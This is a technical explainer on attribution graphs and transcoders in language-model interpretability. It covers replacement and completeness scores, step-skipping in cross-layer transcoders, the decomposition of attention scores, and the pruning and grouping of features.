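The graph completeness score looks at each node separately. Let $f_v$ be the share of node *v*'s input that does not come from error nodes. The score is the average of $f_v$ over the features and the output, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with $B_{o,o}$ set to 1:

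$$\text{graph completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{o,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{o,v}}$$

In the small Dallas graph, the scaled edges into "Austin" are 0.5 from "Texas", 0.2 from "say a capital", 0.2 from the token "Dallas" and 0.1 from the error. "Texas" gets 0.7 of its input from "Dallas", and "say a capital" gets 0.8 from "capital". The replacement score is therefore 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.71. The graph completeness score is (1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8)/1.7, or about 0.83. The completeness score is higher because it counts the explained part of each node's input, whereas the replacement score counts only paths with no error at any step.

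Unlike faithfulness, neither score involves an intervention, so a dictionary could score well on both and still compute "Austin" from "Dallas" differently from the model.

### Per-layer transcoders and neurons

Ameisen and colleagues compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. On one example prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone", the scores were:

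| Dictionary | Graph completeness | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer, 10 million features | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer, 10 million features | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The individual nodes are about equally well explained, but the replacement scores are far apart, probably mostly because of path length. In another example, an analogy about capitals, the average path from an input token to the output had 2.3 steps with the CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders. If each step keeps 80% of the influence free of errors, about 60% remains after 2.3 steps. At 78% per step, about 40% remains after 3.7 steps. The path lengths come from a different prompt, so the match with the table is partly luck, but the calculation suggests that the CLT's advantage comes mainly from having fewer steps where errors can enter.

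Averaged over many prompts, CLTs also did better than per-layer transcoders on the scores and on how often the top token matched. Both did much better than a baseline of the MLPs' own neurons, in which Ameisen and colleagues set every neuron below a certain activation to zero. They chose the threshold so that the remaining neurons were about as interpretable as the features of their smallest dictionaries. Without a threshold, neurons would leave no reconstruction error at all, so the comparison depends heavily on this choice. (In 2026, researchers repeated the capital task with neurons.)

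The multi-lab group also found that CLTs generally had higher replacement scores than per-layer transcoders in GPT-2, even with roughly equal numbers of parameters, though not dramatically higher. They tested skip transcoders too, which add a linear map to per-layer transcoders and which Paulo and colleagues had expected to work well for circuits. The linear map lowered reconstruction error in GPT-2 but did not improve the replacement score, perhaps because it passes on errors from earlier layers. In a small Llama model, it seemed to help somewhat, though less than using a CLT.

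### Open tools and dictionaries

Haiku's weights and its CLT are not public, so outsiders cannot rerun the original Dallas experiment. They can run the method on open models with circuit-tracer, a library that two Anthropic Fellows, Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, developed with mentorship from two of the method's creators. Given a model, a set of transcoders and a prompt, the library computes and prunes the graph, displays it for labelling, and runs interventions. By default, the graph covers the ten most likely next tokens, or fewer if those make up 95% of the probability. Users can also choose another target, such as the difference between the logits for "basketball" and "football", to isolate what raises one above the other.

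Transcoders are often much larger than the model they explain, so the library loads most of their decoder weights from disk only when they are used. This allowed Hanna and colleagues to support models with up to 14 billion parameters, while earlier open tools had supported models with up to 2 billion.

The website Neuronpedia offers the same functions without programming. By the time of the multi-lab report, its users had generated more than 7,000 graphs. In August 2025 it limited prompts to 64 tokens, partly because longer prompts have more active features. Neuronpedia (2026) added graphs that include attention.

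The package page for PyPI's *circuit-tracer*, version 0.5.0, which comes from a fork of the project, lists these ready-made dictionaries:

| Model | Per-layer transcoders | Cross-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | yes | 426,000 or 2.5 million features |
| Llama 3.2 1B | yes | yes |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | yes | none listed |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | yes | none listed |
| GPT-OSS 20B | none listed | yes |

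Most open dictionaries are per-layer, so graphs made with them have longer paths and probably lower replacement scores than Anthropic's published graphs. But the main finding about Dallas doesn't seem to depend on Anthropic's model or dictionary. When the multi-lab group gave Gemma-2-2B the prompt "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", "Texas" features activated first, followed by "say Austin" features. The graph also had direct paths from Dallas to Austin.

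### Dividing the features among layers

Training a CLT requires a way to control how many features are active in each layer. The original recipe uses a sparsity penalty, which determines these numbers during training. Researchers therefore cannot set the total in advance and may have to repeat an expensive training run to get the total they want. A simple alternative, TopK, keeps only the *k* strongest features in each layer. This fixes the total but gives every layer the same number, even though some layers are harder to reconstruct than others.

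Zhuo and colleagues keep a fixed total and let the layers compete for it. For each token, they multiply every feature's activation by the length of its joined decoder vectors, rank the features of all layers together, and keep the top 360. They tested this on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers, with 32,768 features per layer. (The multi-lab group had tried a similar rule in 2025 and got competitive early results.)

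| Rule | Active features per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU with a penalty | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
| Ten features in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| 360 features across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

The last two columns are averages over 100 prompts. The shared total raised the replacement score by a modest 0.04 and the graph completeness score by only 0.008 compared with ten features per layer. The two training runs were otherwise the same, so the gain probably comes from the allocation.

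The comparison with JumpReLU is less informative because Zhuo and colleagues used a different sparsity penalty from the original recipe, and 41% of the resulting features were dead, meaning they had not activated on any recent training data. JumpReLU had the worst reconstruction but the second-highest replacement score, so reconstruction error is a poor guide to how much of a graph will run through features. Zhuo and colleagues attribute the high score to JumpReLU's extra active features, which give the graph more paths.

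The shared total also changed where features are active. Most layers from 10 to 22 got 12 to 14 features per token, and the last layer got fewer than one. The middle layers are the hardest to reconstruct, so it makes sense that they got more. The last layers got few features of their own even though they are not especially easy to reconstruct. With ten features per layer, about 25% of the variance was unexplained in much of that part of the model. They got few because features from earlier layers can write to them while adding little to the total. For the same reason, a CLT can learn to skip steps that the model performs.

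## What attribution graphs leave out: skipped steps and attention patterns

On the Dallas prompt, a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) could have left out the Texas step even if the model used it. A CLT feature can write to every later layer, so an early "Dallas" feature could supply the output that a later MLP computes from "Texas". The reconstruction would be just as good, but the graph would go straight from Dallas to Austin. Attribution graphs also treat attention patterns as fixed, so they show what a head copied from one token to another but not why it attended to that token.

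### Two steps reproduced in one

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates step-skipping in a tiny model whose weights the researchers set by hand. The model computes (*a* XOR *b*) AND (*c* XOR *d*), where each input is +1 or −1 and XOR is true when its two inputs differ. It has two MLP layers and no attention. The first layer has four neurons and the second has one:

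$$e = \text{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

If *a* and *b* differ, either *e* or *f* is 1. If *c* and *d* differ, either *g* or *h* is 1. The sum in the second layer reaches 2, and *i* equals 1, only when both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. With enough pressure towards sparsity, it reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features worked as a lookup table. Four stood for the four inputs that make the expression true, and wrote the intermediate values and the final answer together. The other four detected matching pairs and corrected the output.

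A graph built from this CLT has no path from the intermediate values to *i*. According to the graph, erasing *e*, *f*, *g* and *h* after the first layer would leave the answer unchanged, but in the real model it would make *i* 0 on every input.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours the shortcut

If a dictionary copied the five neurons, three features would be active when both pairs differ, two in the first layer and one in the second. A CLT can handle the same input with one feature. For example, JumpReLU(*a* − *b* + *c* − *d* − 3) is 1 when the inputs are 1, −1, 1, −1 and 0 for the other fifteen input combinations. That feature can write *e* = 1 and *g* = 1 to the first layer's output and *i* = 1 to the second's. A per-layer transcoder could use the same feature in the first layer but would need another one to write *i*.

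With a separate lookup feature for each of the 12 inputs on which any neuron is active, the counts are:

| Input | How many of the 16 | Copy of the neurons | Per-layer lookup | Cross-layer lookup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither pair differs | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average active features | | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |

The usual CLT penalty also grows with the length of a feature's joined decoder vectors, but writing to *N* layers with equal strength multiplies that length by only √*N*. With the constants in the penalty set to 1, the penalty is tanh(√3), or about 0.94, for the lookup feature above and 3 × tanh(1), or about 2.28, for the three neuron copies together.

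Training did not find this lowest-penalty solution. The CLT that the researchers describe in detail has about two active features per input, more than it would need to copy the neurons (though they standardised the outputs before training, so the counts aren't strictly comparable). The experiment shows that a CLT can reconstruct everything and still skip a step, but the claim that the penalty pushes it to do so depends more on the argument about the size of the penalty than on the experiment. Real models also have far more possible inputs, and a lookup table for all of them might need more features than any dictionary has.

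### Signs of skipping in language models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the researchers looked for indirect signs of skipped steps. They trained a CLT and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small, each with 10,000 features per layer. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in its first layer as in later ones, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout. They also used public dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and added up the positive edge weights into the top logit on several dozen prompts. With the CLT, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1, while with per-layer transcoders it built up steadily across the layers.

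Skipping steps would produce these patterns, but so could merging repeated writes into early features, which CLTs are also meant to do. Active features also don't always concentrate in the early layers. In the CLT that Zhuo and colleagues trained, they were concentrated in the middle layers.

A more specific example comes from the MIT software licence, which Gemma-2-2B has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". In the per-layer graph, two groups of late features combine to produce this word. One promotes forms of "sell", and the other responds to lists of present-tense verbs and promotes more such verbs. The verb-list features also activated at the expected place in 11 of 20 other prompts with such lists and in none of 20 controls, so they are not specific to the licence. Suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling" and had a similar effect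 in a made-up licence.

The researchers found no counterpart to the verb-list features in the CLT graph. Its "sell" features get their input mostly from features in layers 0 and 1 that identify tokens or are always active. Someone reading the CLT graph would conclude that Gemma recites the licence from memory, while the per-layer graph suggests that it combines memory with ordinary grammar. The interventions favour the second account, but they don't show how much grammar contributes when nobody intervenes.

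Ameisen and colleagues had already reported a similar discrepancy. In their per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the two concepts then reinforce each other over several layers. The CLT graph shows none of this. They acknowledge that the CLT is unfaithful to the extent that the original model contains the same loop.

### Is perfect reconstruction enough?

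A commenter on the toy model objected that a single MLP layer could compute the whole expression, so a one-layer CLT that always gives the right outputs might count as faithful. Lange, one of the researchers, replied that the real circuit has two steps, so no one-step CLT can be faithful to it. A CLT is meant to show how the model solves the task, and perfect reconstruction doesn't guarantee that.

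Another commenter cared about unfaithfulness only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested testing the toy model on values other than +1 and −1. The researchers didn't report such a test, but we can work out an example for the 12-feature lookup table. If *a* = 2, *b* = −1 and *c* = *d* = 0, the model computes *e* = 2 and *i* = 1. None of the lookup features exceeds zero, so the CLT outputs 0 for both.

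Lange thought faithfulness should require more than good predictions, since two programs can multiply every pair of numbers correctly by different methods. In circuit research, though, good predictions depend more on getting the method right than this example suggests. Researchers use graphs to predict what happens when they change something inside the model, and a graph with a missing step can get those predictions wrong even on familiar prompts.

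The researchers propose penalising each decoder vector separately, so that writing to ten layers incurs about ten times the penalty of writing to one. They also suggest letting a feature write only to the next few layers, which would also reduce the compute needed for training. They had not tested either idea. A commenter who had tried separate penalties on Qwen3 models saw little change in how active features were spread across layers.

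### Per-layer transcoders can take shortcuts too

A per-layer transcoder can't skip from one layer to a later one, because each layer's features must produce that layer's output from its actual input. In the toy model, its second-layer features did read the intermediate values. But a transcoder can still reproduce a layer's output by a method the layer doesn't use.

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) studies a layer that computes the absolute value of each coordinate as ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). Olah trained a transcoder on random sparse inputs, replacing about 5% of them with copies of a single point that has 1 in the first three coordinates and 0 elsewhere. The transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the layer treats it like any other input. Three ordinary features could have handled the point, but one special feature is sparser. Olah found that this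 happens only when the data repeat a point and the training rewards sparsity.

Software licences are repeated many times in ordinary training data, so this kind of shortcut, as well as skipping layers, could explain why the CLT represents the MIT licence as pure memorisation.

Per-layer transcoders also produce longer paths and give error nodes more influence, as the capital-analogy and "telephone" graphs showed. Their advantage in the toy model doesn't clearly carry over to broader tests. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed features in their research model, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders predicted the direction of the response about equally well. Per-layer transcoders had smaller errors one layer later, but with the largest dictionaries their errors then grew slightly faster. The best check on a claim about intermediate steps is to build a graph with each kind of transcoder and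 interrupt the disputed step in the original model.

### Why a head attended to a token

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Its attribution graph has a strong edge from "Sally" features at the earlier name to the "Sally" logit. This edge shows that the model copied the name, but not how it selected which earlier word to copy, because the graph is built with frozen attention patterns.

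Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain attention by splitting up each head's score. For every pair of tokens, a head computes a query from the current token's residual stream $x_q$ and a key from the earlier token's stream $x_k$. The score is their dot product. If SAEs decompose both streams into features, the score splits into products of feature pairs:

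$$x_q^\top W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} f_i(x_q)\, f_j(x_k)\,\left(v_i^\top W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms with a bias or an error}$$

A head's attention score between the current token and an earlier one is exactly the sum of terms for each pair of features active at the two tokens. Each term is the product of the two features' activations and a fixed weight, which depends on $W_{QK}$, the matrix that combines the head's query and key weights. With 100 active features at each token there are 10,000 pairs, so Kamath and colleagues rank the terms by size and examine the largest.

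Kamath and colleagues also need to know which heads matter for a given edge. In a transcoder graph, two features may be many layers apart, and information can travel between them through chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the residual stream as a thirteenth route, there are more than 370,000 possible paths across five layers. They avoid this problem by training SAEs on the residual stream at every layer and drawing edges only between neighbouring layers. Each path along an edge then passes through at most one head, so they can compute every head's share of the edge.

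With the SAEs, an edge that passes through an MLP may again have a weight specific to one prompt, which is the problem transcoders were supposed to solve. Kamath and colleagues accept this because the alternatives they tried, such as replacing the attention layers with transcoders, accumulated more error across layers and produced graphs dominated by error nodes.

### Aunt Sally

The model prepares for the copying when it processes the first "Aunt Sally". At "Sally", query-side "first name" features interact with key-side features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". This makes a group of heads attend to "Aunt" and move information from it to "Sally", where the model then represents the word as the name of an aunt.

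At the second "Aunt", another set of heads scores a token higher if it is a name, and higher still if it is the name of an aunt or uncle. "Sally" meets both conditions, so the heads attend to it and copy it.

One feature pair can determine where a head attends. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a query feature at the second "Aunt" has an activation of 2, the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature at "Sally" has an activation of 3, and the fixed weight between them is 0.5. The pair adds 3 to the attention score for "Sally". If all other terms add 0.5, and the only competing token has a score of 0.5, "Sally" gets $e^{3.5}/(e^{3.5}+e^{0.5})$, or about 95% of the attention. Without the pair's contribution, it gets 50%.

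Kamath and colleagues tested their account by suppressing the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally" only where the chosen heads compute their attention scores, so the rest of the model still received the features. Haiku stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names instead, which is good evidence that these features guide the copying. They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of Haiku's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, probably because later heads normally compensate when earlier ones stop attending.

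The method can also correct a wrong guess about how a model reaches its answer. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when the colour is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another group does so when they don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" only in the queries of these heads changed the answer to "No". Kamath and colleagues had expected Haiku to recall the banana's colour and compare it with the one in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that. The features at "banana" that feed the answer didn't explain the difference between the two answers, so a graph with frozen attention would have missed it.

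### What the scores still omit

A token's score only partly explains how much attention it gets, because tokens compete for attention. In the example above, if the other token's score rose from 0.5 to 3.5, attention to "Sally" would fall from 95% to 50% even if its own score stayed the same. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the scores of all tokens, including feature pairs that reduce attention, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones. They also leave positional information for later work, which matters if a text mentions two aunts and the model should copy the more recent name.

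Error nodes also remain a problem. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads attend to the option marked by "correct answer" features, and moving those features to another option changes Haiku's choice. But error nodes obscure much of the information Haiku uses to identify 1945 as correct, so the graph explains how Haiku finds the option marked as correct but only partly how it determines which option that is.

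*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) avoids dictionaries by extracting the signals that determine where each attention head attends directly from the original model's activations and query–key weights, in a single forward pass. This removes the risk that a replacement model works differently from the original.

### Testing the graphs in the original model

Swapping the Texas features for California ones tested the Dallas graph in the original model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that this check is partly independent, because the features come from the replacement model but the effect of changing them is measured in the original.

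Agreement between the outputs of the original model and its replacement is weaker evidence. The toy CLT matched its model on every input and still lacked half of the circuit. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) uses transcoders to compare circuits in models of four sizes. The smallest model's replacement matched the original on 98.7% of tokens, and the study concludes that a poor decomposition can't explain why a certain type of circuit was missing at that size. The toy CLT shows that matching outputs don't rule out that explanation.

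In 2026, Mazur and colleagues tested graph predictions more directly on the image generator FLUX.1. They ablated single features in the original model and compared the effects on later features with the influence their per-layer transcoder graph predicted. They judged the overall agreement comparable to what Ameisen and colleagues found in a language model. However, feature pairs with similar predicted influence could have actual effects that differed by a factor of ten or more, especially when the predicted influence was low or moderate.

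Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports a test of whether a feature's connections reveal what it does. Two CLT features seemed to represent "green", judging by the texts that activated them most and the output tokens they promoted. When the researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing the first feature changed the answer to "Red", while suppressing the second had no effect. This second feature had strong connections to later features for hexadecimal colour codes. When the researchers asked for the hex value of green, suppressing it changed the answer from green's code to blue's.

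They then assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which changed the answer to a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the candidates in each group, given different information about them. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random guessing would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Average score |
|---|---|
| Most active texts | 0.457 |
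| Texts and promoted output tokens | 0.446 |
| Texts and connected later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Labelling features by the texts that activate them most, the usual method, was barely better than guessing in this test, partly because the researchers chose features that looked alike. Connections helped more than output tokens did. Even so, a score of 0.355 means the right feature ranked about second on average in a group of four. The connections are fixed weights adjusted for how often two features are active together, not edges from a graph of the particular prompt, so the result is little evidence of how accurate individual graphs are. Anthropic presents the result as preliminary.

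## From a large graph to a readable circuit: thresholds, grouping and aggregation

The prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" has about ten tokens, and Haiku's largest cross-layer transcoder (CLT) averages 235 active features per token, so the attribution graph has roughly 2,350 features. Each feature can feed any feature in a later layer at the same token or a later one. If the features are spread evenly over tokens and layers, there are about 1.5 million edges. The diagram that Lindsey and colleagues drew from this graph has a few boxes.

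Some of the reduction happens before the graph is complete. Finding a node's incoming edges takes a backward pass, and storing them takes memory, so *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* traces inputs only for the 7,500 most influential features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues start from the output, find the nodes with the most influence on it, trace their inputs, and repeat until they reach a set number of nodes. They treat untraced nodes as error nodes.

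### Keeping a share of the influence

To prune the graph, Ameisen and colleagues measure each node's influence on the output with the same scaled edges and path sums as in the replacement score. If the graph has several output tokens, they weight each by its probability. They then rank the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, stopping before their combined influence exceeds a chosen share of the total.

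Here is a graph with four nodes and invented edge weights:

| From | To "Texas" | To "city" | To "Austin" (output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token "Dallas" | +2 | +0.8 | +3 |
| "Texas" feature | | +0.2 | +6 |
| "city" feature | | | −1 |

The scaled edges into "Austin" are 0.3 from "Dallas", 0.6 from "Texas" and 0.1 from "city". Those into "city" are 0.8 from "Dallas" and 0.2 from "Texas", and "Texas" gets all its input from "Dallas". Working back from the output, the influences are:

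- "city": 0.1
- "Texas": 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.62
- "Dallas": 0.3 + 1 × 0.62 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 1.00

These add up to 1.72 because influence that passes through several nodes counts at each of them. "Dallas" and "Texas" account for 94% of the total, so a threshold of 95% removes only "city".

The next step is to prune the edges. With "city" gone, "Austin" gets two thirds of its input from "Texas" and one third from "Dallas". An edge's score is its scaled weight times the influence of the node it enters, with the output counting as 1. The edges from "Dallas" to "Texas" and from "Texas" to "Austin" both score 0.67, and the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" scores 0.33. Pruning keeps the strongest edges until their combined share of the total score reaches the threshold. The two strongest hold 80% of the total, so a threshold of 98% keeps all three edges. A threshold of 75% removes the shortcut, and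 a reader would conclude that the model reaches Austin only through Texas.

Ameisen and colleagues keep about 80% of the node influence and then 98% of the edge influence by default. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one five-hundredth of the edges. They picked these thresholds by hand to get graphs of a manageable size, and they call them arbitrary. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* limits each graph to 4,096 features and then keeps 80% of the node influence and 95% of the edge influence.

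On a prompt that asks for an acronym, Ameisen and colleagues compared four node thresholds. They counted the removed nodes as errors when they computed the graph completeness score:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Graph completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

Cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 137 lowers completeness by only 0.04, but cutting it further to 55 lowers completeness by another 0.13. The larger graph is worth the extra reading if the claim is that some route does *not* exist. This graph is smaller than most. Even after default pruning, a graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

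### Keeping everything above a fixed effect

Marks and colleagues keep every node whose estimated effect on the metric exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.1. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) similarly drops attribution-graph edges whose weight is below a small constant, and human experts derive the final circuit from what remains.

A fixed threshold has a clear meaning in the units of the metric, but the size of the circuit then depends on how strong the effects are. Suppose a behaviour has a total effect of 10, made up of 20 strong features with an effect of 0.2 each, 100 weak features with 0.04 each, and 4 error nodes with 0.5 each. Suppose also that the effects add up, so the share of the total effect that a circuit keeps equals its faithfulness. On a second prompt, the model uses the same mechanism, but every effect is 40% as large.

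| Rule | Nodes kept | Faithfulness | Error nodes' share of the kept effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.03, first prompt | 124 | 1.0 | 20% |
| Above 0.1, first prompt | 24 | 0.6 | 33% |
| Above 0.1, second prompt | 4 | 0.2 | 100% |
| Top 80% of the effect, either prompt | 74 | 0.8 | 25% |

At the same threshold of 0.1, the first prompt seems to have a circuit made mostly of features and the second seems to have one made only of error nodes, even though the mechanism is the same. Error nodes remain at high thresholds because each one combines everything the dictionary missed at one place, whereas the dictionary may split a similar amount of influence among dozens of features.

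Something like this probably happened in the agreement circuit for Pythia, where 17 of the 114 error nodes passed the threshold, along with only 69 of the many active features. Error nodes make up a large share of that small circuit partly because it was heavily pruned, and features would probably make up a larger share of a larger circuit.

Keeping a share of the influence avoids the problem of scale, but it returns a graph of similar completeness, relative to the original graph, whether or not the features explain much. It also treats inputs that nearly cancel as important. If a feature gets +5 from one source and −4.9 from another, the method assigns each source about half of the influence, although together they contribute only 0.1.

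### Positions with the same role

To describe how a model performs a task, and not just how it handles one prompt, researchers have to combine results from many prompts. The original method for sparse feature circuits either averages effects at each position across templated sentences or sums them over positions in free text. Both approaches can hide a mechanism that acts on only some of the data.

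Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured how much summing over positions changes the result. Their circuits consist of attention heads and other model components, not dictionary features. One task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They ranked GPT-2 small's edges twice, once by summing the absolute scores across positions and once by summing the signed scores, so that opposite effects could cancel. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries. Lists made with the same rule from different samples of the data differed in only 3.9%.

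They found a second problem of about the same size. Summing absolute effects over positions can rank an edge with a small effect at many positions above an edge with a large effect at one. Ranking edges by their largest effect at any position instead changed 17.5% of the top 1%, while using different samples changed 3.6%. Dictionary features are active on few tokens, so this problem probably affects them less than it affects attention heads.

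Keeping positions separate is easy if all prompts have the same length, but "the war" and "the Black Plague" take up different numbers of tokens. Haklay and colleagues therefore use a schema, which divides each prompt into labelled spans that always come in the same order. In prompts like "The war lasted from 1453 to 14", one span is the subject, whether that is "war" or "Black Plague". The method computes edge scores between tokens, sums them for each pair of spans, and averages over prompts. To test the circuit, it converts each edge between spans back into edges between tokens.

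A language model can write the schema. Haklay and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet propose three versions from different samples, merge them, and apply the result to every prompt. The first schemas did not reflect how the studied model processes the text. For the year task, for example, Claude put all four digits of the start year in one span, but the studied model needs the last two digits for the comparison. When they showed Claude which tokens the model's output was most sensitive to, Claude split the year after the second digit, as a human designer had.

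With these marks, circuits from automatic schemas were as faithful as those from human schemas on three tasks in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, where faithfulness is how often the circuit and the full model predict the same token. Both kinds of circuit needed far fewer edges than circuits that ignore position. A schema still can't combine "The doctor thanked the nurse" with "The nurse was thanked by the doctor", because the roles come in a different order. Effects can still cancel within a span, because the method sums them over the span's tokens.

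### When no feature recurs

Merging attribution graphs across prompts is also difficult because different features can play the same role on different prompts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each "say during" feature was active on only some of the prompts, and features in larger dictionaries were less general. Keeping only the nodes that all twelve graphs share would therefore remove the final "say during" step, even though the model outputs the same word every time.

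One way around this is to describe the connections between features over a large body of text, without building a graph for each prompt. The fixed weight $V_{ij}$ between an earlier feature *i* and a later feature *j* doesn't depend on the prompt, but many large weights connect features that are never active together. Ameisen and colleagues therefore multiply each weight by the average activation of *i*, giving more weight to tokens on which *j* is more active:

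$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_i\, a_j]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}\; V_{ij}$$

Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is 2 if $V_{ij}$ is 0.5 and *i* has an average activation of 4 under this weighting. It is 0 if the two features are never active together, however large $V_{ij}$ is. For a feature that promotes the names of games, the connections with the highest TWERA were much easier to interpret than those with the largest raw weights.

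The correction also removes some real connections. If *i* always switches *j* off, the two are never active together, so their connection gets a weight of 0. The formula also leaves out everything that passes through attention. It is more useful as a summary of what usually feeds a feature than as a merged circuit for a task.

*ADAG* (2026) merges features into groups, using a profile of where each feature's input comes from and what it contributes to the output over a dataset of examples. Features with similar inputs often have opposite effects on the output, so the method compares the two parts of the profile separately, sets negative similarities to zero, and takes the harmonic mean. Two features with similarities of 0.9 for inputs and 0.4 for outputs get 2 × 0.9 × 0.4/(0.9 + 0.4), or about 0.55. If the output similarity were −0.5, they would get 0, which gives no basis for grouping them.

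This prevents a group from containing features that cancel each other out when someone steers with it. *ADAG* scores its clusters partly by whether each feature's profile is closer to others in its own cluster than to those in other clusters. A high score means the clusters are compact on this dataset, but they may not hold on new prompts.

### Groups made by hand

People made most published supernodes by hand. In the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model completes with "DAG", three features respond to "digital" in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues merge them because only the word's initial D matters for this prompt and all three features feed the same later nodes. In a text about electronics, the three features might belong in separate groups.

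Researchers group features according to the claim they want to make. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes group features by the texts that activate them, the tokens they promote, or their edges. They generally want features in a group to promote each other and to have effects of the same sign on later nodes. They also tried clustering by decoder vectors and by the graph's edges, but no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. A group, or supernode, can include a feature that mainly does something else. For example, one feature in their "Michael Jordan" group is more active on the word "synergy".

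Labels are another source of error. Ameisen and colleagues found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones, but they could check their own labels thoroughly only for arithmetic, by running every sum of two numbers below 100, and they found numerous mistakes there. For example, they had labelled one feature, based on ordinary texts, as detecting sums that end in 5, but it detected a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Features for refusals or rhymes have no such complete list of inputs, so similar mistakes there would be hard to notice.

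The researchers also deliberately leave parts of the computation out of the final diagrams, often features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that indicates a maths problem. They intentionally don't measure how much of the behaviour the remaining boxes account for. The completeness scores above describe the pruned graph, which can have ten times as many nodes as the diagram.

Someone on a Neuronpedia podcast estimated that an experienced person spends about two hours on one prompt. Much of that time probably yields nothing publishable, since Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of their prompts, a share they say is hard to quantify precisely. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, and a graph could satisfy a reader by matching their expectations without being accurate. Even in the successful cases, Lindsey and colleagues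 think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

### Automatic labels and groups

Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026), in *CLT-Forge*, automate the labels but not the groups. Their open library trains a CLT, finds the texts that most activate each feature, and can have a language model write a description from them. It uses circuit-tracer to compute and prune the graph. The user then defines clusters, connects them, and intervenes on whole clusters at once. (The library also advertises compression, but this applies to the stored training data. It reduces the activations for a one-billion-parameter model from about 20 terabytes to 4 and does nothing to shrink the graph.)

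*Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) introduces probe prompting, which tests features on new sentences before grouping them. For the Dallas prompt, a language model generates concepts such as "Dallas", "Texas" and "capital". The pipeline puts each concept in a short sentence, such as "A city in Texas, USA is Dallas", and records where each feature is most active. A feature that peaks on "Dallas" in most sentences goes into a "Dallas" group. If a feature in layer 7 or later peaks mainly on words like "is", just before the same content word, the pipeline labels it as promoting that word.

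Checking a feature's behaviour on probes can correct a misleading label. One feature in the Dallas graph was automatically labelled "AssemblyCulture", but its behaviour on the probes suggested a connection with Texas. The text that activated it most was a Texas government document.

On five prompts for Gemma-2-2B, the selected features had an average replacement score of 0.54 and a graph completeness score of 0.83, compared with 0.70 and 0.90 for the graphs they came from. These scores barely measure the quality of the grouping, because they depend on which features the pipeline kept. Shuffling those features among the groups would barely change the scores.

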